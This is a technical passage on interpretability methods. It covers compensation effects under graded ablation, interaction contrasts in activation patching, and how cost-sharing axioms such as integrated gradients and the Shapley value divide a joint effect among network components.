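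### Compensation that is already present

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are already at work in the clean run, although the terms "backup" and "repair" suggest that they stay idle until another component fails. If a component constantly opposes a signal, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like a repair.

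An ablation alone can't tell these accounts apart, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied a signal gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons from their value on the actual statement (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much later neurons and other fixed directions in the weights contributed to the right verdict. A component that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise, whereas a constant opposition should give a straight line:

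contribution = own + γλ

As with the product term in a + 2b + 4ab, the effect of one component changes in proportion to the value of another. A negative γ means the later component opposes the core signal. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it, the fitted line for true statements gives a contribution of about −1.06 in the clean run, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 at the opposite end.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That ratio is weak evidence about the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values reasonably well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points did considerably better. The evidence supports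 a response that is gradual and present from the start, but not exactly linear.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. The two results may be compatible, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing it does.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the IOI circuit by varying name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, about seven times the next largest. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting the right name.

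Vaidyanathan and colleagues' knockouts gave similar results for the backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers, the effect of head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, and that of head 10.2 from +0.05 to +0.31. These two heads also have the steepest slopes among the seven later heads that Ahmad and colleagues label as backup name movers. Heads 10.1, 10.10 and 9.0 barely changed, and the first two also have slopes near zero. Some of the heads labeled "backup" therefore seem to do much the same thing whether or not the name movers are working.

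### Testing whether an effect carries over

In the experiments so far, later heads recompute their outputs after a patch. An upstream head A may therefore change the effect of a downstream head B either because B writes something different or because the rest of the model combines the same outputs nonlinearly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) isolates the second possibility and shows why patching one head at a time generally can't test it.

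The difficulty is that such patches reach only some combinations of values for A and B. Patching B leaves A at its clean value, while patching A makes B recompute its own. Suppose that heads A and B output single numbers a and b, that both are 1 in the clean run, that B copies A, and that the metric includes the term 5(a − 1)(b − a). This term is zero when only B is patched, because a is still 1, and zero when only A is patched, because b equals a. No single patch can reveal the term, even though it equals −5 when A is set to 0 and B is held at 1.

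Kadu and colleagues call the set of states that an experiment visits its reachable set. Two hypotheses about the metric are indistinguishable if they agree everywhere on that set. The paper calculates how much is left undetermined when the candidate hypotheses are all the polynomials of degree 3 or less and each head responds linearly to earlier heads. With two heads, this class has 10 dimensions, and patching one head at a time leaves 3 undetermined. With five heads, it leaves 40 of 56 undetermined, or 71.4%.

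Nonlinear connections make complete blindness less likely. If A reaches B through a normalisation, single patches can completely miss only polynomial terms of degree 5 or higher, and in the softmax case that Kadu and colleagues analyse, they can't completely miss any. These proofs concern idealised connections, so the researchers also examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches were never completely blind to any cubic hypothesis, but they often gave only weak evidence. In 171 runs, the kind of interaction that single patches tend to miss was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both layers were patched together.

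Such comparisons are sensitive to the range of the patches. When the joint patches covered a narrower range than the single patches, 105 of the 185 runs appeared to contain some direction that joint patching tested less well. Matching the ranges reduced that number to 9.

To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues force the outputs of both heads. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A outputs u and B outputs v, with 0 standing for a head's own clean output. For a given v, B's effect when A outputs u is E(u) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0). The four-point contrast is the amount by which this effect changes when A moves from its clean output to u:

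T(u, v) = E(u) − E(0)

This is the mixed second difference of the forced outputs. If T is zero, B's effect carries over. Ordinary single patches give Y(0, v) and Y(0, 0), but not the other two values in the difference.

They applied this test in GPT-2 small, with each of the four S-inhibition heads as A and each of the three name movers as B. After they discarded runs in which the output hardly varied, 31 runs on three prompts remained, each with 256 combinations of forced outputs. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 0.00709 logits (root mean square), or 2.62% of the effect's typical size. Individual combinations could deviate more. The largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect, and the largest in any run was about 0.30 logits.

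A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight templates. The change had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, and it did in all eight templates. The 1% limit is more informative, because 0.10 logits is more than ten times the original median. However, the range includes exaggerated patches and was typically about 6.5 times the size of an ordinary effect, so the 1% limit typically allows a change of about 6.5% of an ordinary effect.

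The replication did not settle whether S-inhibition heads interact with name movers more than arbitrary heads do. Kadu and colleagues used four early heads with no known role in the task as controls. The control heads' contrasts were so small that only 111 of 268 runs exceeded numerical noise by the required factor of ten, compared with all 281 runs for the S-inhibition heads. The median contrast was 0.000233 logits for the control heads and 0.012 for the S-inhibition heads, but the registered rules didn't allow a conclusion from this difference. The control heads are also in layers 0 to 3, while the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so depth could explain a difference even if the measurements were precise enough. Kadu and colleagues therefore still classify the result as exploratory.

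Fitting a model to single patches did not make up for the missing measurements. A cubic model fitted this way had a median error of 7.45 logits on the contrasts, compared with 0.010 logits for always predicting zero.

### Small contrasts and large interactions

The 2.62% and the INT of −2.281 for head 9.9 measure different things. INT compares head 9.9's effect in two runs on different prompts, so it includes everything that the change of prompt alters. Kadu and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, change one S-inhibition head, and force the name mover's output. Forcing the output removes the main way the two heads affect each other, because S-inhibition heads work largely by changing where the name movers attend. The other name movers' outputs can still change, but they do so in both of the runs that share the changed S-inhibition head, so most of their change cancels in the subtraction.

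The pair term xINT has the opposite sign from the four-point contrast and also differs from it in the same way. When only A is patched, B recomputes its output in the pair term but is held at its clean output in the contrast. Suppose again that B copies A, and that the metric is B's output, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Noising A, B or both lowers the metric to 0, so the pair term is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, as large in magnitude as the full difference between the two runs. When B's output is forced, changing A doesn't affect the metric, so the four-point contrast is 0.

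## Axioms for sharing a joint effect, and when they settle the split

Economists have studied rules for dividing a joint effect for decades, in work on what they call cost sharing. When several users share a facility whose cost depends on all their demands together, a cost-sharing method determines what each user pays. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) mentions that Cornell University adopted one of these methods for its internal telephone bills.

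Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended the theory to any known function whose inputs change from one set of values to another. Activation patching fits this description:

| Cost sharing | Activation patching |
|---|---|
| User | Component |
| Demand | Shift in the component's activation between the two runs |
| Cost function | Metric as a function of the components' activations |
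| No demand | Every component at its corrupted value |
| Cost share | Credit |

Let f(x₁, …, xₙ) be the metric when a researcher sets the n components to activations x₁ to xₙ. Let x⁰ be the corrupted activations and x¹ the clean ones, so the joint effect is f(x¹) − f(x⁰). An attention head outputs a vector, but a single number can describe its state, with 0 for the corrupted output, 1 for the clean output, and a fraction for a blend of the two. Suppose for now that no component in the set takes another's output as input, as with heads in the same layer.

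In one of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, a firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Returning only the amount, the price or the rate to its old value lowers spending by 18, 82.5 or 30 respectively. These reductions sum to 130.5, which is more than the total change, just as the noising effects in an AND gate sum to more than the total effect.

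Cost sharing doesn't match patching exactly. A cost never falls when a user demands more, so cost shares are never negative, but a negative name mover lowers the logit difference and may deserve negative credit. Demands also start from zero, while activations start from their corrupted values. Dividing the metric from zero up to the clean values, dividing it again from zero up to the corrupted values, and subtracting the credits can give credit to a component whose activation never changed. Suppose the metric is ab, where a is A's activation and b is B's. If a is 1 in both runs and b is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, equal splits give each component 1.5 for the clean run and 0.5 for the corrupted run, so A gets a credit of 1.

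### Six axioms

The cost-sharing literature starts with conditions that a good method should satisfy, rather than with a formula, and works out which methods satisfy them. Here φᵢ(f) denotes the credit given to component i when the metric is f.

Completeness requires the credits to sum to the joint effect:

φ₁(f) + … + φₙ(f) = f(x¹) − f(x⁰)

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that this gives meaning to the size and sign of a credit. For example, a credit of 0.5 accounts for 0.5 of the change in the logit difference.

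The additivity axiom requires that φᵢ(f + g) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(g) for any two metrics f and g. Since the logit difference is the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, a head's credit for the difference must equal its credit for "Mary" minus its credit for "John". If 0 means corrupted and 1 means clean on every prompt, a head's credit for the average metric must also be the average of its credits on the individual prompts. Additivity doesn't connect credits for logits with credits for probabilities, because a probability is a nonlinear function of the logits.

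Samet and Tauman show that two more concrete conditions can replace this axiom in their setting. First, the price of a bundle should be the sum of the prices of the goods in it. Second, goods that a firm produces independently of each other, such as cars and shoes, should have independent prices. In a network, if two heads are merged into one component, its credit should be the sum of theirs, and groups of heads that don't interact should not affect each other's credits.

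The dummy axiom gives zero credit to a component that the metric does not depend on. In a trained network, almost every component affects the output for some activations, so a local version, which Sun and Sundararajan also use, is more relevant. It gives zero credit to a component if the metric does not depend on it anywhere in the box between the corrupted and clean values. Having no effect when patched alone does not meet this condition, so the axiom allows both heads of an OR gate to get credit.

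The dummy axiom also reflects one position in a dispute about fairness, called "full responsibility", under which people pay any costs clearly traceable to their own demand. *Fair allocation of production externalities* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2007) contrasts this with the kind of sharing found in post offices, which often charge the same for rural and urban letters although their costs differ. Full responsibility seems the natural choice for attribution, since the credits are supposed to describe what each component does.

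Under the symmetry axiom, two components get equal credit if they have the same clean value and the same corrupted value, and if swapping their activations never changes the metric. In the earlier example, where the metric falls from 4 to 0 only if both redundant heads are noised, each head must get 2 if the pair meets these conditions. Raw activations rarely match this closely, so the axiom seldom applies by itself.

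Affine scale invariance requires the credits to stay the same when one changes the unit or zero point of an activation and adjusts the function to match. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare this to converting a model's temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The scale of a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, is just as arbitrary. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing the model's output. Under this axiom, one can rescale every component that changes between the runs to go from 0 to 1, and symmetry then applies to any two components with interchangeable roles.

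The last axiom, non-decreasing positivity, comes from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). If moving any component towards its clean value never lowers the metric, whatever values the others take within the box, then no component may get negative credit. Samet and Tauman had used a similar axiom for prices. A single harmful component, such as a negative name mover, breaks this condition, and the axiom then doesn't directly limit the signs of the credits. Sun and Sundararajan use a stronger version that applies to each component separately, so a component that never lowers the metric can't get negative credit even if others do lower it.

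### Routes from corrupted to clean

A path method moves the components from their corrupted to their clean values along a route and credits each one with the change it causes on the way. Let γ(t) be the point reached at time t, with t running from 0 to 1. During a short step, component i moves by γᵢ′(t) dt, which changes the metric by the slope ∂ᵢf times that movement. Adding up the steps gives

φᵢ(f) = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

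In each step the components' contributions sum to the change in f, so every path method is complete. Path methods also satisfy additivity, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and dummy, because the metric has zero slope in a component that it doesn't depend on. These axioms still leave a wide choice. For the metric a + 2b + 4ab, four routes give the following credits:

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit of A | Credit of B |
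|---|---|---|
| A moves first, then B | 1 | 6 |
| B moves first, then A | 5 | 2 |
| Both move together, a = b = t | 3 | 4 |
| B lags behind, a = t and b = t² | 7/3 | 14/3 |

Moving all components together along the straight line gives integrated gradients, which economists call the Aumann-Shapley method. The Shapley value, or Shapley-Shubik method, switches the components one at a time and averages each component's credit over all possible orders. For the two heads here, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows, 3 and 4, the same as integrated gradients.

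Friedman (1997), in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, showed that every cost-sharing method that satisfies the additivity and dummy axioms is a weighted average of path methods, possibly of infinitely many. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof. Anyone who accepts these axioms can therefore choose only the paths and their weights.

Cost sharing starts by assuming completeness, which here means that prices cover the cost exactly. Samet and Tauman drop this assumption but keep additivity, rescaling, positivity and a requirement that goods with the same effect on cost have the same price. The prices that satisfy these axioms are averages of the slope along the straight line, with any non-negative weights. Putting all the weight on the final point gives marginal-cost prices. In the example, these are the slopes at the clean end, 5 and 6, which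 equal the noising effects. Adding completeness back leaves only equal weights along the line, which gives integrated gradients.

### The missing assumption

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients for neural networks in 2017, relied on Friedman's cost-sharing theorem to argue that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks. The theorem assumes that the cost is zero at zero demand and never falls as demand rises, and that cost shares are never negative. A network's metric can rise or fall, so credits must be allowed to be negative as well as positive.

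Their counterexample uses the metric ab, with A moving from 0 to 1 and B equal to 0 at both ends. The joint effect is zero. Consider a route that raises b to 1, then raises a to 1, and finally lowers b back to 0:

1. Raising b changes nothing, because a is 0.
2. Raising a increases the metric by 1, so A gets +1.
3. Lowering b reduces the metric by 1, so B gets −1.

The rule is complete, additive and consistent with the dummy axiom, but it gives B a credit of −1 even though B has the same activation in both runs. An average of monotone routes, on which each component moves only towards its clean value, could not give B a negative credit. The metric never falls when a or b rises between 0 and 1, so every step of a monotone route contributes zero or more.

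The theorem holds again once non-decreasing positivity is required. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for metrics with continuous slopes, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. (Linearity is additivity plus the condition that scaling the metric by a constant scales the credits by the same constant.) The proof turns the network's metric into a cost-like function. It shifts and flips the activations so that the corrupted values are zero and the clean values are positive, then adds a weighted sum of the activations steep enough that the total never falls. Friedman's theorem applies to this total. Because the added sum is linear, each component's credit for it is the same on every path, and subtracting that credit leaves an average of path methods for the original metric.

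They also extended the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, whose slopes can jump, as long as the routes almost never run along points where the slope is undefined. This condition can fail for integrated gradients because, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out, max(a, b) has no well-defined partial slopes anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the method gives no answer there.

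Without non-decreasing positivity, it was an open question whether every method that satisfies the other axioms must use routes of some kind. Routes can also double back in practice, because moving a model's input along a straight line can make an internal neuron's activation rise and then fall. Non-decreasing positivity is therefore a substantive assumption when the components are inside the network.

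### When the route doesn't matter

The credits have the same sum on every route because the sum depends only on the endpoints. To find out when each individual credit is also the same, we can compare two monotone routes for heads A and B that differ only around a small rectangle, where A goes from a₀ to a₁ and B goes from b₀ to b₁. Between the corners (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁), one route moves A first and the other moves B first.

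If A moves first, it gets f(a₁, b₀) − f(a₀, b₀) for this part of the route. If B moves first, A gets f(a₁, b₁) − f(a₀, b₁). The second amount minus the first is

f(a₁, b₁) − f(a₀, b₁) − f(a₁, b₀) + f(a₀, b₀) = ∬ ∂²f/∂a∂b da db

with the integral taken over the rectangle. The left side is the mixed second difference that measured the interaction between two heads, but on a smaller rectangle. If A's credit is the same on every route, the integral must be zero however small the rectangle is and wherever it lies. For a smooth metric, the mixed derivative must then be zero everywhere between the two runs.

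With more components, one can hold the others still while going around the rectangle, so the argument applies to A paired with each of them. If all of A's mixed derivatives are zero, the slope of the metric in a depends only on a, and

f = g(a) + h(all other components)

A's credit is then g(a¹) − g(a⁰) on every route, where a⁰ and a¹ are its corrupted and clean values. If this is true of every component, the metric is additively separable. A single component can satisfy the condition even if others interact. For example, if the metric is a + bc and all three components move from 0 to 1, A always gets 1, while the split between B and C depends on the route.

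Sun and Sundararajan use Stokes' theorem to show more generally that, for two components, the credits from two routes that don't cross differ by the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between them. So the curvature that produces INT also makes credit depend on the route. Two routes can still give the same credits if positive and negative curvature cancel in the area between them.

### Three levels of agreement

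How far the axioms settle the split depends on the metric's form. The table uses the test from the derivation above, plus a weaker one that Sun and Sundararajan prove. In the examples, every component moves from 0 to 1.

| Form of the metric | Derivative test, for all i ≠ j | What agrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 | All path methods | a² + b³ |
| Multilinear plus separable | ∂³f/∂xᵢ²∂xⱼ = 0 | Integrated gradients and Shapley value, but not single orders | a + 2b + 4ab |
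| Anything else | Fails for some pair | In general, neither orders nor the two averages | a²b |

For a separable metric, the axioms settle the split without routes. Additivity lets us treat the metric as a sum of functions that each depend on one component. For each function, the dummy axiom gives every other component zero credit, and completeness gives the whole change to the component the function depends on. Each component's credit is therefore its single effect, which noising and denoising both measure correctly. In economic terms, each user pays the cost of serving that user alone, as Moulin and Sprumont note in *Responsibility and cross-subsidization in cost sharing*.

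A multilinear function is linear in each component when the others stay fixed, so it can contain products such as ab or abc but no powers such as a². For these functions, Sun and Sundararajan proved that any method satisfying additivity, the local version of dummy and their componentwise positivity axiom gives the same credits as some weighted average over the orders of switching components on. For example, the route on which b = t² gives credits of 7/3 and 14/3, which match a weight of 2/3 on "A first" and 1/3 on "B first". One can compute these credits from only the results of switching components fully on or off, although the route passes through intermediate activations.

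The weights can still be chosen freely, and the choice makes a large difference. In the example of the firm's spending, the change in price accounts for 44 if it comes first and 82.5 if it comes last. Adding symmetry (in the form called anonymity, where relabelling the inputs doesn't matter) and affine scale invariance leaves only one method. It assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which sum to 86.

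Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy these axioms, so they agree on multilinear functions. One can also show this without the axioms by giving each component an independent, uniformly random switching time between 0 and 1. Every order is equally likely, so the average credits are the Shapley values. When component i switches at time t, each of the others has already switched with probability t. Because the metric is multilinear, the expected effect of switching i equals the metric's slope with respect to i at the point on the straight line where every component is at t. Averaging this slope over t gives the integrated gradients credit for i.

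Each component in a product of k components that all move from 0 to 1 therefore gets a credit of 1/k. The three redundant heads, any one of which can keep the metric at 1, also get 1/3 each. In the XOR gate a + b − 2ab, switching either head alone changes the output, but the joint effect of switching both is zero. Since the heads are interchangeable, completeness and symmetry force both credits to be zero. The dummy axiom guarantees zero credit for a component that does nothing, but a component with zero credit may still affect the output.

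Some fields report the interaction as a separate term. In investment analysis, the standard breakdown of a portfolio's return relative to a benchmark has one term for the choice of asset classes, one for the choice of assets within them, and a leftover term for the product of the two changes. Sun and Sundararajan regard the leftover as uninformative and divide it between the other two. Dividing it makes the credits complete but hides the size of the interaction. Two heads with credits of 3 and 4 might not interact at all, or, as in a + 2b + 4ab, their interaction might be larger than either head's denoising effect.

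### Where integrated gradients and Shapley part

If the metric is a²b and components A and B both move from 0 to 1, their joint effect is 1. The metric stays at 0 until both have moved, so whichever moves second gets the whole effect. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives each component 1/2. Integrated gradients follows the straight line a = b = t, where the slope is 2ab = 2t² for A and a² = t² for B, so it gives A 2/3 and B 1/3.

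The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) divides the unit square into two triangles. Sun and Sundararajan show that for two components the methods agree exactly when the mixed derivative has the same integral over both triangles. For ab, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so both integrals are 1/2 and the methods agree. For a²b, it is 2a, which integrates to 2/3 over the triangle where a > b and 1/3 over the other, so the methods disagree.

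Sun and Sundararajan prove that if the two methods agree for every choice of starting and final values, the metric must be multilinear plus separable. Agreement for one pair of runs on a particular prompt doesn't show that the metric has this form. For example, for the metric a²b + ab², both methods give each component a credit of 1 when a and b move from 0 to 1, because the two components are interchangeable.

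The methods also differ in how finely they divide the change. Suppose A and B each move in K equal steps, and we average A's credit over all ways of interleaving the steps. For a²b, A's credit is (4K − 1)/(6K), which is 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two and 0.65 for ten, and approaches 2/3 as the steps get smaller. Sun and Sundararajan describe this limit for well-behaved functions in general, explaining that as the steps get smaller, most routes stay close to the straight line.

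Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour the split given by integrated gradients. For a product of powers whose inputs start from zero, this method divides the total in proportion to the exponents. For a¹⁰⁰b, it assigns 100/101 to A and 1/101 to B. The Shapley value assigns half to each, which they call naive given the structure of the function.

However, the exponents depend on where one measures the component. Suppose a neuron receives an input a and outputs a², which a later layer multiplies by b. The product is a²b as a function of the neuron's input, but ub as a function of its output u. Switching the neuron fully between its two states has the same effect whether a researcher patches the input or the output, so the Shapley value is 1/2 both times. Integrated gradients gives the neuron 2/3 when the input is patched and 1/2 when the output is patched. Affine scale invariance doesn't rule this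 out, because squaring is not just a change of unit and zero point. The Shapley value satisfies a stronger condition, ordinal invariance, under which any order-preserving change of scale leaves the credits the same.

A metric like a²b can easily arise in a transformer. An attention head multiplies two vectors, a query and a key, to get a position's weight, then multiplies that weight by a third vector, the value. If A's output feeds both the query and the key while B's feeds the value, the result contains a term in which A appears twice and B once. A standard head also uses softmax, a nonlinear function, to turn the query-key products into weights, which takes the metric further from multilinear.

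Ordinary patching can't detect any of this, because it sets each component to either its corrupted or its clean activation. With n components, there are 2ⁿ such results, and exactly one multilinear function matches them all. Integrated gradients applied to that function gives the Shapley values, a construction that Sun and Sundararajan trace to Owen. If 0 stands for corrupted and 1 for clean, ab and a²b produce the same four results. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test blends of the two activations, which may not have occurred in either original run.

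The methods disagree mainly about whether those blends should affect the credit. The on/off results seem more relevant for dividing the effect of swapping activations between two runs, but they leave out most of the evidence about how the metric responds as activations change gradually. The six axioms don't settle the choice, because both methods satisfy all of them. Requiring a single monotone route, instead of an average, would favour integrated gradients, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show is then the only method with symmetry and affine scale invariance. Other axioms from economics could also decide, including proportionality, which favours integrated gradients, and demand monotonicity, which favours averages over orders.

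## Axioms that cannot all be kept

Two further axioms from cost sharing separate integrated gradients from the Shapley value, because each method satisfies one of them and breaks the other.

Proportionality requires that when the metric depends only on the components' total movement away from their corrupted values, each component's credit is proportional to its own movement. Economists call this average cost pricing for homogeneous goods, where two customers who buy the same fuel pay the same price per litre. The axiom seems natural for a transformer because two heads can write different amounts along the same direction of the residual stream, and a later layer that reads only that direction receives their total.

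Demand monotonicity applies to any component A for which raising the activation never lowers the metric. If A's clean value moves further above its corrupted value and nothing else changes, A's credit must not fall. For example, a head should not lose credit because it responds more strongly on one clean prompt than on another.

### Proportionality against demand monotonicity

Every corrupted value in these examples is 0. If the metric is (a + b)³ and the clean values are a = 1 and b = 2, the joint effect is 27. Proportionality requires credits of 9 and 18, which integrated gradients gives. The Shapley value instead gives A a credit of 10, the average of the 1 it adds if it changes first and the 27 − 8 = 19 it adds if it changes second, and gives B the remaining 17. The cube is the lowest positive integer power for which the two methods disagree. For (a + b)², both give 3 and 6, because a²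 + b² + 2ab is multilinear plus separable.

Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity on the metric ab/(a + b), which never falls when a or b rises. The metric's slope in a is b²/(a + b)², which stays constant along the straight line from the origin because a and b grow in the same ratio. Integrated gradients therefore gives A a credit of ab²/(a + b)². With b = 1, raising a from 1 to 3 raises the joint effect from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers A's credit from 1/4 to 3/16. The Shapley value doesn't violate the axiom in this example. The metric is 0 unless both components have moved, so each gets half of the joint effect, and A's credit rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

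These examples show only that two particular methods fail, but a uniqueness theorem turns the second failure into an impossibility result. Billera and Heath, and separately Mirman and Tauman, proved that integrated gradients is the only cost-sharing method that satisfies additivity, dummy, scale invariance (the unit of measurement doesn't matter) and proportionality. Integrated gradients breaks demand monotonicity, so no method satisfies all five axioms.

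Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, mapped out the conflict more fully. They took additivity and dummy for granted and considered four more axioms: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality, and a cap on what a user can pay when the goods are interchangeable. Three pairs of these axioms can be satisfied, and each pair picks out a method or a family of methods:

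| Method | Axioms satisfied | Credits for (a + b)³ at (1, 2) | Credits for ab/(a + b) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Scale invariance, proportionality | 9, 18 | 3/16, 9/16 |
| Shapley value and other averages over orders | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity | 10, 17 (Shapley) | 3/8, 3/8 (Shapley) |
| Serial cost sharing | Demand monotonicity, cap | 4, 23 | 1/2, 1/4 |

No other combination is possible, so demand monotonicity and proportionality conflict even without scale invariance. Weighting the orders unequally doesn't make the Shapley value proportional either. The order "A first" would need a weight of 5/9 to give A its proportional credit of 9 at (1, 2), but a weight of 4/9 to give A its proportional credit of 18 at (2, 1).

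The third method, serial sharing, comes from Moulin and Shenker's *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). With n users of a single good, the user with the smallest demand q₁ pays 1/n of the cost of producing nq₁. Users with larger demands also pay that amount, then divide the additional costs among themselves in the same way. As a path method, serial sharing moves all components at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its clean value. For (a + b)³, A and B first move together to (1, 1), which raises the metric to 8 and gives each 4. B then moves alone to 2 and gets the other 19.

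"The same speed" is meaningful only if the components share a unit. If b is measured in units twice as large, its clean value becomes 1, both components reach their clean values together, and the serial credits change from 4 and 23 to 9 and 18. When a researcher describes every component by a blend from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), serial sharing is the same as integrated gradients. It can therefore differ from integrated gradients only when applied to raw activations, whose units are often arbitrary.

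### Which axiom to give up

Integrated gradients breaks demand monotonicity when a component has diminishing returns. As a grows, the metric ab/(a + b) approaches b, so B becomes the bottleneck and credit shifts from A to B. The shift is most abrupt when the metric is the minimum of a and b. With b = 1, raising a from 0.9 to 1.1 drops A's credit under integrated gradients from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

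*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) discusses the minimum of two inputs with values 5 and 1, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. The paper lists Shapley credits of 2.5 and −1.5, but this is an arithmetic error. The minimum is 0 when either input is 0, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi don't consider either method clearly better in this case. One can argue that only the component with the smaller value matters, or that both do because removing either brings the metric to 0.

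Sudden jumps in credit are a drawback in practice because two nearly identical activations can get very different explanations. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that this can happen in networks with ReLU or max functions. They also proved that if the metric's gradient changes gradually, so do the integrated-gradients credits.

The conflict disappears for some metrics. Integrated gradients satisfies demand monotonicity if the metric's slope in each component never falls as any component rises. Products of components with positive coefficients meet this condition. Sun and Sundararajan credit this result to Redekop and extend it to every scale-invariant path method. If the metric is multilinear plus separable, integrated gradients equals the Shapley value and so satisfies demand monotonicity whatever the signs of the coefficients. The choice between axioms matters for metrics outside these classes,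 which saturating functions such as softmax often produce.

According to Sun and Sundararajan, Friedman and Moulin themselves thought proportionality was not very natural because it applies to only some problems. This objection is weaker for transformers, because the residual stream adds components together and gives them a common unit. But the axiom does not cover two heads that write in different directions, or one head that controls where another attends. Demand monotonicity applies more widely and seems especially important when comparing a head's credit across prompts.

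### From costs to network metrics

Network metrics, unlike costs, can fall as a component moves towards its clean value, so applying these theorems to patching requires justification.

For the impossibility, the argument is short. A rule meant for all metrics must also handle the ones that never fall. If it satisfied all the axioms for every metric, it would satisfy them for these too, and restricting it to them would produce the cost-sharing method that the theorem rules out. (The metric ab/(a + b) has a kink at the origin, but a small constant added to the denominator removes the kink and barely changes the credits.)

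One gap remains, because cost shares are never negative while credits may be. Demand monotonicity and the local dummy axiom together close it. The local dummy axiom gives zero credit to a component with the same activation in both runs. If the metric never falls as the component's activation rises from there, demand monotonicity prevents its credit from falling below zero.

Uniqueness is harder to carry over, because allowing negative credits admits rules that the theorem doesn't cover. Sundararajan and Najmi tried to avoid this problem by writing any metric as the difference between two cost functions, which would make each credit the difference between two cost shares. From this they concluded that integrated gradients is the only rule that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry.

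Lundstrom and colleagues found that this argument has the same flaw as the one for path methods. A rule can assign negative credits even for a cost function, so its credits for the two parts need not be valid cost shares. As with path methods, requiring non-decreasing positivity restores the claim.

Even a valid theorem about all metrics has limited force for a particular metric. Sun and Sundararajan point out that a researcher usually knows the function before choosing the method, and that several methods may satisfy the axioms on that function. Similarly, axioms that conflict in general may not conflict for the model being studied.

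### Dividing the rest again

Consistency compares a problem with a smaller version of itself. Suppose that A, B and C share a joint effect, and a researcher settles C's credit first. A and B then divide what remains, which is given by a reduced metric:

f′(a, b) = f(a, b, c) − φ_C(a, b, c)

Here c is C's clean value, and φ_C(a, b, c) is the credit C would get if A and B had clean values a and b. A rule is consistent if dividing f′ gives A and B the same credits as in the original problem.

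For the metric a²bc with all three clean values equal to 1, integrated gradients gives A, B and C credits of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. C's credit for general a and b is a²b/4, and subtracting it leaves a reduced metric of 3a²b/4. Integrated gradients gives A two thirds of this and B one third, so their credits are again 1/2 and 1/4. The Shapley value gives each component 1/3. The reduced metric is then 2a²b/3, and A and B again get 1/3 each. A rule that used the Shapley value for three components but integrated gradients for two would fail the test, because A's credit would change from 1/3 to 4/9.

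C's credit must be recalculated at each a and b, because subtracting a fixed 1/4 everywhere would also lower the reduced metric at the corrupted end, so A and B would still have a joint effect of 1 to divide.

Friedman showed in 2004 that integrated gradients, the Shapley value and serial sharing are all consistent. Friedman's *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing* extends this result to averages over orders with unequal weights and to weighted versions of the other methods. Consistency therefore gives no basis for choosing between integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

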